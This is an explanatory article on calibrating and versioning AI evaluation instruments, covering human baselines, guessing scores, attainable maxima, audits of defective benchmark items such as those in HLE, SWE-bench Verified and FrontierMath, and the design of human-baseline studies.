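# Calibrating and versioning measurement instruments in AI evaluation: checking the ceiling of a scale against human performance

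## What a score can and cannot say on its own

An AI evaluation is a test that turns a model's behaviour into a number. Developers, regulators and customers use these numbers to choose between models, follow progress and decide whether a model is safe to release. Just as a chemist checks a balance against known weights before trusting a reading, evaluators need to calibrate a test by tying points on its scale to performances of known quality, most often those of competent people. Versioning is the accompanying record-keeping that lets a reader tell whether two scores a year apart came from the same test.

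Suppose a developer wants to know how candid its model is, meaning whether it admits mistakes, states what it does not know and volunteers unwelcome facts. The developer writes thirty questions, and a second language model (a *model judge*) marks each answer from 0 to 10 against written criteria. The average is 4 out of 10, which looks like a failing grade, and the developer considers delaying the release. Then a group of careful people answer the same questions, and the same judge marks their answers, without information about who wrote them, at an average of 4.5.

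The human score of 4.5 changes how the model's 4 should be interpreted. The model is half a point below careful people, and most of the six points above it may be out of anyone's reach. The 4.5 has several possible explanations. The judge may mark harshly (a tendency called severity), the rubric may reserve its top marks for answers no sensible person would write, or some questions may be defective. The people may also have been less candid than they supposed, in which case 4.5 is a fair mark and everyone has room to improve. The human score does not settle which explanation is true, but it weakens the developer's first interpretation, that the model is unusually evasive.

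Before the people took the test, the developer had an *unanchored scale*, a scale with no point tied to a known performance. Such scales are common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) and found that 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline. For tests of AI agents, *AppSci-Bench* (2026) still describes non-AI baselines as rare.

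### The parts of an instrument

Several parts produced the 4, and any of them could have changed it. Together they make up the *instrument*: the test items, the prompts that present them, the tools the answerer may use, the *rubric* (the written criteria and points), the *judge* (the person or model that assigns scores) and the scoring rule that combines the marks. The term "instrument" comes from the social sciences. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which urges AI researchers to borrow from those fields, uses it for all the procedures and materials that produce a measurement.

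*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of laboratory judgment, clearly shows the parts of a measurement instrument. Its items are 756 questions about organic synthesis and materials science, each with photographs, spectra or other evidence from real laboratory work. Models answer without external tools. Each question has its own rubric describing what earns 3, 2, 1 or 0 points. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mark every answer independently. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, averaged across the two judges.

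Even the range of a scale is part of the instrument. A judge may use a 5-point scale differently from a 10-point one, although 2 out of 5 and 4 out of 10 are equal as fractions. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) describes a test for this, in which the same model scores the same text on two scales that differ in one feature, such as having five points or eleven. The researchers then convert both scores to a 0–1 range and compare them.

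### Four points on a scale

Anyone reading a score needs to know where four points lie, and test-makers usually print only one of them.

The *guessing score* is what an answerer gets without the ability under test. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it is 25%. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, set it at 10% for a test called MMLU-Pro, on the assumption that every question had ten options. A user, ekurtic, pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine options, which puts the true figure between 10.2% and 14.0%. For rating scales, *CogGym* (2026) finds the guessing score by drawing random responses from the range each item allows and scoring them the same way as the models' answers.

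Even when answers are written, the working floor of a scale may be above zero. Li and colleagues gave eight models 100 of their questions with mismatched images, so that the evidence no longer fitted the experiment, and the models still averaged 19.3%. This is not pure guessing, because the models could draw on the question text and on general chemistry, but it is probably closer to the working floor than zero is.

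The *human baseline* is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same instrument under stated conditions. The description matters as much as the number. In *AppSci-Bench*, two people attempted each task and could use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline is for people with AI help. The paper treats their attempts as points of comparison rather than as exemplary solutions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a broader group, a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, given the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system.

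The *attainable maximum* is the highest score a faultless answerer would receive, given the errors and ambiguities in the instrument. If 6 answer keys in a 100-item test are wrong, a faultless answerer scores 94. Readers can easily confuse this maximum with the human baseline, since people lose marks both when they fail and when the question has no good answer. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark about what a person is doing, why, and what comes next, tries to separate the two. Three raters answered questions on 320 samples and received zero for any question they declared unanswerable. The paper then recomputes human and model scores on only the samples that most raters found answerable.

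The *nominal maximum* is the highest score the scale allows, such as 100% or 10 out of 10. It doesn't have to be measured, which may be why so many readers compare scores only with it.

### Rescaling a score

A short formula places a raw score between the guessing score and whichever reference the reader chooses:

rescaled score = (score − guessing score) / (reference − guessing score)

Guessing comes out as 0, and a performance equal to the reference comes out as 1. Suppose that in the candour example the developer feeds the judge the same vague stock reply to all thirty questions, and it earns 1 out of 10. The model's raw score of 4 then has two rescaled values:

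- with the nominal maximum as reference, (4 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0.33;
- with the human baseline as reference, (4 − 1) / (4.5 − 1) = 0.86.

The model's score is a third of the way from the score expected from guessing to the maximum possible score, and six-sevenths of the way from guessing to the score careful people get. Both figures are correct, so a rescaled score is as hard to interpret as a raw one unless its reference is given.

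The Open LLM Leaderboard used the nominal maximum as the top of its scale. In the worked example in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, a raw score of 60% on GPQA, a four-option test, becomes 46.67 out of 100. This method is equivalent to an old correction for guessing in examinations, which *STEER-ME* (2025) also uses. The correction gives one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong one, where n is the number of options. With four options, a raw score of 60% becomes 0.60 − 0.40/3, or 0.467.

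The choice of reference makes a large difference. On the 100-question subset of *LabOPBench*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 43.7%. Under the same scoring protocol, five people at PhD level averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. If 19.3% is used as a proxy for the guessing score, the model is 30% of the way from there to the nominal maximum, 92% of the way to the PhD average and 209% of the way to the undergraduate average.

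That last figure depends heavily on the undergraduates' average, which is only 11.7 points above the bottom of the scale. An error of up to three points in that average could move the 209% to anywhere between 166% and 280%. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari games as a test for AI, reports an extreme case of this problem that came from dividing each agent's score by a random player's score. In the game Freeway, the random player scored close to zero, so agents with raw scores of 10 to 20 ended up with scores in the thousands.

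### Absolute and relative readings

An absolute reading of a score is a conclusion about one model, such as that it can do 44% of this work or is candid enough to release. A relative reading is only that one model did better than another on the same instrument. Relative readings don't require the instrument to be as accurate. If a judge takes a point off every answer, every absolute reading is wrong, but the ranking stays the same.

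*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that in older work on image recognition, model rankings on one dataset largely carried over to others, while accuracies did not. The essay warns against assuming the same of language models, because their developers train them on different and mostly unknown material, and because adding a weak model to a benchmark that pools many tasks can change the order of the leading ones. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports contradictory rankings even from benchmarks designed to test similar skills. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top model performs well.

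Both readings become unreliable at the ends of a scale. In a *ceiling effect*, strong performers bunch together at the highest score the instrument can award, and the remaining differences between their scores mean little. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports this in games such as Atlantis and Video Pinball, where evaluators stopped play after 30 minutes. Several agents had almost identical scores because each had collected about as many points as the time allowed. In a *floor effect*, a test is so hard that a weak model and a very weak one both score at the level of guessing.

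A ceiling is easy to miss when it lies well below the nominal maximum. Li and colleagues read overall scores of 28.8% to 45.8% as leaving substantial room for improvement, but the PhD average of 45.9% on the subset makes that less certain. Specialists in the exact procedures might well score much higher, which would show that the room exists. If they could not, much of the upper half of the scale is unusable, and a better model could not earn a higher score.

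### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* means that the same answer gets the same score every time it is judged. *Validity* means that the score measures what its makers claim it measures. An instrument can be reliable without being valid. For example, a candour judge that rewards phrases like "I may be wrong" could score an answer the same way every time while measuring hedging instead of candour.

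The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the case of Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, tapped out correct answers to arithmetic problems, and a 1904 inquiry judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face, so its correct answers measured how well it read faces.

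Pfungst removed the suspected rival explanation for a score and watched whether the score changed. The mismatched images in *LabOPBench* work in a similar way. Average scores fell from 37.5% to 19.3% with them, which is fair evidence that the benchmark measures use of the images and not only knowledge of chemistry. Comparing tests provides another kind of evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree to some degree (*convergent validity*), and that the pattern of agreement should also distinguish one ability from another (*discriminant validity*).

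Wallach and colleagues hold that users of an instrument must re-examine its validity in each new context, and moving a test from people to models is a large change of context. Mitchell's group gave people and models a set of visual puzzles and asked for the rule behind each answer. When their answers were correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. So a model that matches the human baseline score may have reached it in a different way.

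### Errors that an unanchored scale invites

**Calling a model weak when people do no better.** The developer in the candour example nearly made this mistake. A reader who saw only the model's 43.7% on *LabOPBench* might make it too, although the model was just 2.2 points behind the PhD participants. There were five people in that group, so the gap would have closed if one of them had scored 11 points lower.

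A model can appear superhuman because human performance was measured badly. For years researchers rescaled Atari scores so that 100% stood for a single human baseline, which Toromanoff and colleagues describe as a beginner's. The agent Rainbow had a median score of 200% on that scale. Measured against human world records, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. World records are a demanding reference, and perhaps the wrong one for many purposes, but the usual baseline could not support the claim that an agent was superhuman, because that claim is a comparison with the best people.

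A risk threshold is hard to interpret if no one knows what level of ability the score represents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, points out that a score of 60% does not by itself show how much real-world risk a model poses. In its fictional example of how to give the score meaning, novices with an undergraduate science degree score 60% on questions easier than real laboratory work. A lower score is then strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a higher one is only weak evidence that it has that skill. If the human participants had too little time or no reason to try, their score comes out too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is. Comparing only with other models can make a model look less dangerous than it is, because the comparison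 models keep improving and a worrying level of ability can come to look normal.

A change in the instrument can be mistaken for a change in the model. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared several implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found that the same models received widely different scores, enough to reorder the ranking. Rescaling can also change scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using stronger models as the upper reference as work went on, and warns that combined scores are directly comparable only under the same set of references. For example, if a model scores 60, with a lower reference of 40 and an upper reference of 80, its rescaled score is 0.5. Raising the upper reference to 90 lowers the rescaled score to 0.4, even though the model's answers are the same.

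## Finding the highest score the test can award

On many published tests, even someone who answered every question correctly would lose marks. The simplest cause is an error in the answer key. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but the key put it below 1, so the correct answer got no credit. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this error and the audit of the whole test that found it.

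Other items have no single right answer. Some allow two defensible readings, a problem that also affects the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and some leave out a fact the solver needs. A few tasks are impossible. Automated code tests sometimes fail a working program because it does the job in a way the test writer didn't expect. Rubric criteria can also conflict. In the candour test, the rubric might give two points for listing every uncertainty and two for answering in a single sentence. If no answer can do both, the highest attainable score is 8 out of 10, even if the judge marks perfectly.

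Some flaws raise the minimum score without lowering the maximum. For example, a code test that passes an empty file gives marks to everyone.

### Auditing the items

An item audit estimates how many items are defective and how much they cost a faultless answerer. It has six steps.

1. Draw items at random from the whole test, or take all of them if the test is short.
2. Have qualified people solve each item without seeing the key. Two people per item, working separately, is a sensible minimum. A reviewer who sees the key first tends to check only that it looks plausible, which is much easier than finding the answer.
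3. Make a separate list of the items that strong models all fail, and compare their wrong answers. If five models from different developers all answer 17 and the key is 12, the key is suspect. Five different answers suggest that the question is merely hard. Agreement is not proof, because models learn from overlapping text and can pick up the same mistake.
4. Give disputed items to an adjudicator who sees the solutions, the key and the models' answers. The adjudicator records what is wrong and whether a correct answer would fail. Some items will remain undecided, and they need a category of their own.
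5. Calculate the defect rate from the random sample only, with an interval.
6. Repair or remove the defective items, and give the repaired test a new version number.

Experts find more defects per hour by checking the failed items than by checking the random sample, but the defect rate among failed items is a poor guide to the rest of the test. An auditor who checks only failed items also misses any item whose faulty key matches the models' answers, so the corrections will usually raise scores and hardly ever lower them.

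Fixing a faulty benchmark problem sometimes requires new model runs. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI found faults in two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so the group could re-mark the answers it had stored. The other was in the problem statement, so the group gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10%. This shortcut assumes that weaker models would have failed the problem anyway.

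### Twelve defects in a hundred items

Suppose the adjudicator finds 12 defective items in a random sample of 100 from a test of several thousand. The best estimate of the defect rate is 12%, but another sample might easily have contained 9 or 16. Wilson's method, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion, uses the formula

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.12), n is the sample size (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 7% to 20%. With 48 defects in 400 items the estimate would still be 12%, and the interval would shrink to between 9% and 16%.

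It is tempting to subtract 12 from 100 and call the attainable maximum 88%. That is right only if a correct answer always fails on a defective item. The general formula is

attainable maximum = 1 − d × (1 − c)

where d is the defect rate and c is the average share of the marks that a faultless answer still earns on a defective item.

Suppose six of the twelve items have a wrong key, so a faultless answer gets no marks on them. Four have two equally good readings, and a faultless answerer picks the reading that matches the key half the time. The last two each contain a muddled sentence that misled neither solver, so a right answer still gets full marks. A faultless answerer can expect 88 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 92 marks. The average c over the twelve items is 4/12, and the formula gives the same 92%. If c is about right, the interval for the defect rate puts the attainable maximum between 87% and 95%.

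Defective items lower a strong model's score by more points than a weak model's. If 12% of a test's items are defective and no answer to them earns credit, a model that gets 10% of the sound items right scores 8.8% on the whole test, about one point lower, while a model that gets 95% right scores 83.6%, more than eleven points lower. Defects that had little effect on scores when a test was new can therefore account for most of the missing points once models have improved.

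### Selecting for difficulty also selects for errors

When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built HLE, contributors first tried each question on several leading models of the time, and only questions that the models failed went on to human review (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for review, and 2,500 of these were included in the public test.

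A filter like this lets nearly every wrong key through. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, the filter removes 760 sound questions and none of the faulty ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21% (50 of 240). Catching them is then up to the reviewers, who spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

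FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. HLE's makers then checked a health-focused subset. The revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts expert disagreement with the answer key at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Estimates for broadly similar questions therefore range from 18% to 30%, partly because the audits counted different things as defects. None of these figures can be assumed to hold for mathematics, which makes up 41% of the test.

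Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the repaired questions had faults only in the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, so more than 27% of HLE was usable before the repairs.

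The models' scores allow a better estimate of how many faults mattered. On text-only questions, the repairs raised GPT-5.2's score by about 10 points overall and by 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the test (10/38). The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. Subtracting 26% would put the original test's attainable maximum at 74%, but this is a rough estimate. The maximum may be higher, because models scored between 8% and 20% on the altered questions even before the repairs, so some of the faulty questions may still have been answerable. Some of the 689 uncertain questions are probably defective too, which would lower it. Models also helped to propose and check the repairs, so some new keys may be biased towards the models' answers.

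The faults also distorted HLE's measure of calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's calibration error on the altered questions fell from 63 to 28. Some of its apparent overconfidence was probably justified confidence in answers that the answer key had marked wrong.

HLE's makers have since produced two cleaner versions. They continually update the first, HLE-Rolling, with corrections. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes it as a place for researchers to move to once leading models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. The second, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, measured a top score of 68% on it in October. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved this score, with 78% on the reasoning half and 58% on the knowledge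 half. Obscure facts may be harder for models than reasoning, but the knowledge half may also contain more defects, since nobody can check a fact by deriving it again. Auditing a random sample of 100 items from each half, as above, would do much to distinguish these explanations.

### Tests that reject working programs

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem description and the existing code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers reviewed each one. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

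OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

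The 138 audited tasks were not a random sample, so their 59.4% defect rate should not be applied to all 500. Doing so would put the highest attainable score at 41%, about half of what models were already scoring. A safer calculation counts only the 82 tasks known to be defective, which are 16.4% of the test. The maximum is then about 84%, assuming that a correct fix always fails on those tasks and that the 362 unaudited tasks are sound. The best model at the time scored about three points below that maximum, so further progress on the test would have revealed little even if the test had no other problems.

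OpenAI's second reason for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified was *contamination*, meaning that models had seen test material during training. Every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its checks found fewer and milder cases.

### Puzzles with no solution

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. In one puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with up to three actor-agent pairs, and three people in larger ones.

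*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment by Alex Lawsen with the model Claude Opus as co-author, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. The scoring program accepted only a complete list of legal moves, so a model that correctly replied that the puzzle had no solution scored zero. Lawsen later described the comment as a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged errors in it, but it is right about the boat. A computer could have checked this beforehand in about a second by searching every arrangement of people and boat, since six pairs allow at most 8,192.

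The unsolvable puzzles account for the zeros from six pairs upward, but the Apple researchers also report a model failing on the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), used only solvable puzzles and found that models could handle more than 100 pairs. These results are compatible because puzzles that large need a boat that holds at least four, and with such a boat a simple routine works for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and the cycle repeats. Three pairs with a boat for two require a search. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, even among solvable puzzles.

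### What a repair can change

FrontierMath needed repairs to almost as large a share of its items as HLE did. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a revision on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of problems, as described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, the highest attainable score on the old version of Tier 4 was 62%. The maximum was probably higher, since some of the corrections may have been minor.

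Defective problems made little difference while models were weak. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%, and even 19 fatal defects would have lowered that score by only about three points. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and Epoch AI normally leaves them out, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. Astra also solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved before. Models have now matched the answer key on every problem at least once, so the highest attainable score on the repaired test is at or very near 100%.

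One miss in total on FrontierMath means at most one miss among the problems that OpenAI had not seen. This matters because contamination is a possible concern, since OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Scores above the estimated maximum

Astra's 97.6% does not contradict the figure of 62%, because the two belong to different versions of the test. Suppose, however, that an audit finds 12 defects in a sample of 100 items, which puts the attainable maximum at 88%, and a model then scores 90% on the unrepaired test. That score is consistent with the audit because, given sampling error, the maximum could be as high as 93% even if a correct answer fails on every defective item. A score well above 93% would need explaining, and the three main explanations predict different things.

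| Explanation | Answers on items marked defective | Score on new, unpublished items of the same kind | Score on the defective items after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Contain details that the task does not supply | Lower | Falls if the repair changes the accepted answer |
| Reward for reproducing a faulty key | Match the key, but experts judge them wrong | Similar if model and question writer share a misconception; lower if the model learned the key in training | Falls |
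| Mistaken estimate | Experts judge them right, using only what the task supplies | Similar | Stays about the same |

GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. Contamination, meaning earlier exposure to the tasks or their fixes in training, may explain some of these results, though the auditors may also have misjudged some tasks. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django, the software in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, question three models about every task over as many as 15 turns. Some of the three models reproduced original fixes word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more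 than its ID.

That is strong evidence of contamination on those tasks, but it does not explain all 31 successes. A programmer who has never seen the hidden tests can sometimes guess a conventional name, and where that happened the task was more feasible than the auditors thought. Reviewing the 31 tasks one at a time would show whether a competent engineer could have reached each passing solution from the description and the code alone. Each task that could be solved this way raises the estimated maximum attainable score by 0.2 points if the audit had counted it as a certain failure.

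## Measuring people on the same test

An audit estimates the score a perfect test-taker could get. To learn how close competent people come to that score, evaluators have to give people the test. They decide what comparison they want, define a population, and recruit from it. They then train the participants, match their conditions to the model's, pay them for effort, and score their answers with the same instrument. Finally, they report who dropped out and how uncertain the result is. A mistake at any of these steps can move the human baseline by several points.

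### Choosing the comparison and the people

Showing that somebody can solve the items is different from measuring how well a particular group does. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer by editing a picture, reports that four unpaid volunteers got 96.1% of a sample of its items right. One volunteer was an author of the paper, and all four clicked or typed their answers instead of editing images. The paper therefore presents the result as a check that the items are solvable, not as a baseline for image editing. The usual mistake is to quote such a check later as "human performance".

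People's average accuracy on a test can be far below the share of tasks that at least some of them can solve. In *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of abstract analogies, undergraduates gave the right answer 69% of the time, but 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two participants. A model that scored 80% would beat the average student but fall well short of what the students can solve as a group.

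The human population for the candour test should be careful professionals, because the developer wants to know whether the model is less candid than a careful professional. A label such as "expert" is too loose to define a group. *AwarenessBench* (2026) defines its three groups of 12 more precisely, as high-school students, current PhD students, and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree.

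Experts often answer questions outside their specialty. An organic chemist may know little more than a good undergraduate about battery materials, and a test that covers both fields will make chemists look weak. The five PhD-level participants in *LabOPBench*, which spans organic synthesis and materials science, may have had this problem. Evaluators can guard against it by recording each participant's field and reporting scores inside and outside that field separately. The problem affects non-experts too. *ARCANA* warns that its human accuracy depends partly on how familiar people are with the things being compared.

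How closely the participants resemble the population depends on how they were recruited. All the human answers in *Spatial-IQ* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, came from NVIDIA's in-house annotation team. Salaried annotators are probably more careful and more practised than the general public, so they are a poor reference for "the average person", though a reasonable one for some other purposes. *StateSight* (2026), another spatial benchmark, describes its 30 adults as a convenience sample and uses them to show whether people can make sense of the test, not to estimate a population's ability.

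Screening can also change who the baseline describes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) recruited 40 people through the online platform Prolific and admitted only those who passed two basic tasks. The paper therefore defines its population, narrowly but accurately, as Prolific participants who succeeded on a basic task.

*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) took the riskier approach of excluding anyone who scored below 65% on the main session, where guessing gives 50%. The cut-off is meant to catch people who press keys at random, but an honest participant who finds the tasks hard can also score below it. If five honest people score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95, excluding the person who scored 60 raises the average from 79 to about 84. A separate attention check, like the one in *ARCANA*, removes careless participants without selecting people by the score the study measures.

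### Matching the conditions

People need some training, or the test measures how quickly they work out the interface. Participants in *Pixels over Symbols* had between two and eight practice trials per task, with feedback. This practice resembles the worked examples that evaluators sometimes put in a model's prompt, so a fair comparison gives examples to both people and models or to neither. Some tasks need no training. In *RoTA-Bench* (2026), which tests the rotation of 3D objects, 20 undergraduates succeeded on every task without practice.

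People also learn during the test. *Spatial-IQ* groups its items by task so that annotators have to learn each definition only once, whereas a model normally starts each item afresh. Comparing people's scores on the first and last quarters of a session shows how much this learning affects their results.

Instructions, tools, time and the number of attempts should match too. The *StateSight* participants answered a fixed set of 60 items with no time limit. They could zoom in on the images, but they could not use calculators, AI systems, internet search, other people's help or scratch drawings. The ban on drawings makes for a fair comparison with a model that must answer at once, but not with one that writes pages of reasoning first. If a model gets four tries at each item and its best answer counts, people need four tries as well. Evaluators who are unsure about a time limit can run a few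 sessions without one. In *RoTA-Bench*, 99% of human runs finished within 4.64 minutes, so a five-minute limit would have cut off at most 1% of them.

Participants who work from home can paste the questions into a chatbot, and the human baseline then partly measures a model. A written ban does little to stop this. Supervised sessions on locked-down computers are much more reliable. Evaluators who can't arrange them can at least check whether people's wrong answers match the common wrong answers of popular models. If the comparison is with people who have AI help, as in *AppSci-Bench*, the evaluator should choose that condition deliberately and give everyone the same assistant.

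Pay affects effort, and a badly designed bonus can distort the human baseline. Suppose participants earn £3 for each correct answer and can skip items without penalty. An easy item that takes 5 minutes and has a 90% chance of success is worth about £32 an hour, while a hard item that takes 45 minutes and has a 40% chance of success is worth £1.60 an hour. Sensible participants will skip the hard items. The baseline will then be too high if the evaluator excludes skipped items, or too low if the evaluator counts them as wrong.

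*Theory of Mind and Persuasion* paid at least £7.20 for a 50-minute session and topped up some slower participants at £9 an hour. This removes much of the penalty for taking time but doesn't reward correct answers. An hourly rate plus a bonus for correct answers, larger for harder items, would do both.

### Scoring, dropouts and uncertainty

People's answers should be scored by the same rule as the model's, but the same rule can still affect the two differently. The students' score in *ARCANA* falls from 69% to 58% under a stricter rule on typing errors. Language models seldom mistype, so the strict rule partly measures students' typing rather than their reasoning. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* found a similar effect on items that ask for a circle around every dot, where people scored 60% under strict scoring and 100% under loose scoring. Reporting both scores for both groups shows how much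 of the gap between people and models comes from the scoring rule.

A test should apply the same scoring rule to people and models when an answer is missing or invalid. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tasks for both, counts missing human answers and invalid model answers as wrong.

People who abandon the whole test are harder to deal with. If 100 people start and 70 finish with an average of 60%, leaving out the 30 dropouts gives a baseline of 60%, and scoring them as zero gives 42%. The first figure is too high if people left because the test was too hard for them, and the second is too low if they left for an unrelated reason, such as an interruption. The evaluator should report both figures, along with the number of dropouts and where they stopped.

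The number of participants determines how precisely the study measures the average. A 95% interval for an average score is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the participants' scores (roughly, how far a typical person is from the average), n is the number of participants, and t comes from a standard table. Take a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points:

- with 10 participants, t is 2.26 and the interval is 60 ± 10.7, or 49% to 71%;
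- with 100 participants, t is 1.98 and the interval is 60 ± 3.0, or 57% to 63%.

A model that scores 66% could be above or below the population average in the first case and is probably above it in the second. With the same standard deviation, groups of 12 like those in *AwarenessBench* would each have an interval of about ±9.5 points, and two such groups would have to differ by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would require about 37 people. Few researchers seem to calculate this in advance. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers in which people rate generated text, a different use of human participants, and found that sample size calculations were exceedingly rare.

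The n in the formula is the number of people, not the number of answers, because a person who is good at one analogy tends to be good at the next. *ARCANA* has 1,659 answers from 80 participants. Treating the answers as independent would give an interval of about ±2.2 points around 69%. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the correct interval would be about ±4.5 points.

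The formula doesn't work when everyone gets full marks. The 20 undergraduates in *RoTA-Bench* completed 400 runs without a failure, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width. But their results don't prove that every undergraduate would do the same. If 14% of undergraduates would fail at least one task in a set of 20, a random sample of 20 people would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

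An interval doesn't correct for recruiting the wrong people or show how the same people would do on other items. How the evaluator divides the items among participants matters here. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion*, each participant did 15 tasks, and each task got one human attempt. This design covers many tasks but can't distinguish a hard task from a weak participant. In *StateSight*, all 30 people answered the same 60 items, so its results can show which items people find easy or hard.

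### How METR times people

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human results to set the scale itself. It measures the length of each task in a collection of mostly software work by how long the task takes a person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%. In METR's revised estimates, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729).

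Where METR has timed people on a task, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful runs only. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, and very slow runs raise it less than they raise an ordinary average. If ten people try a task and four succeed, in 2, 4, 4 and 8 hours, the product is 256 and its fourth root is 4, so the task's length is four hours.

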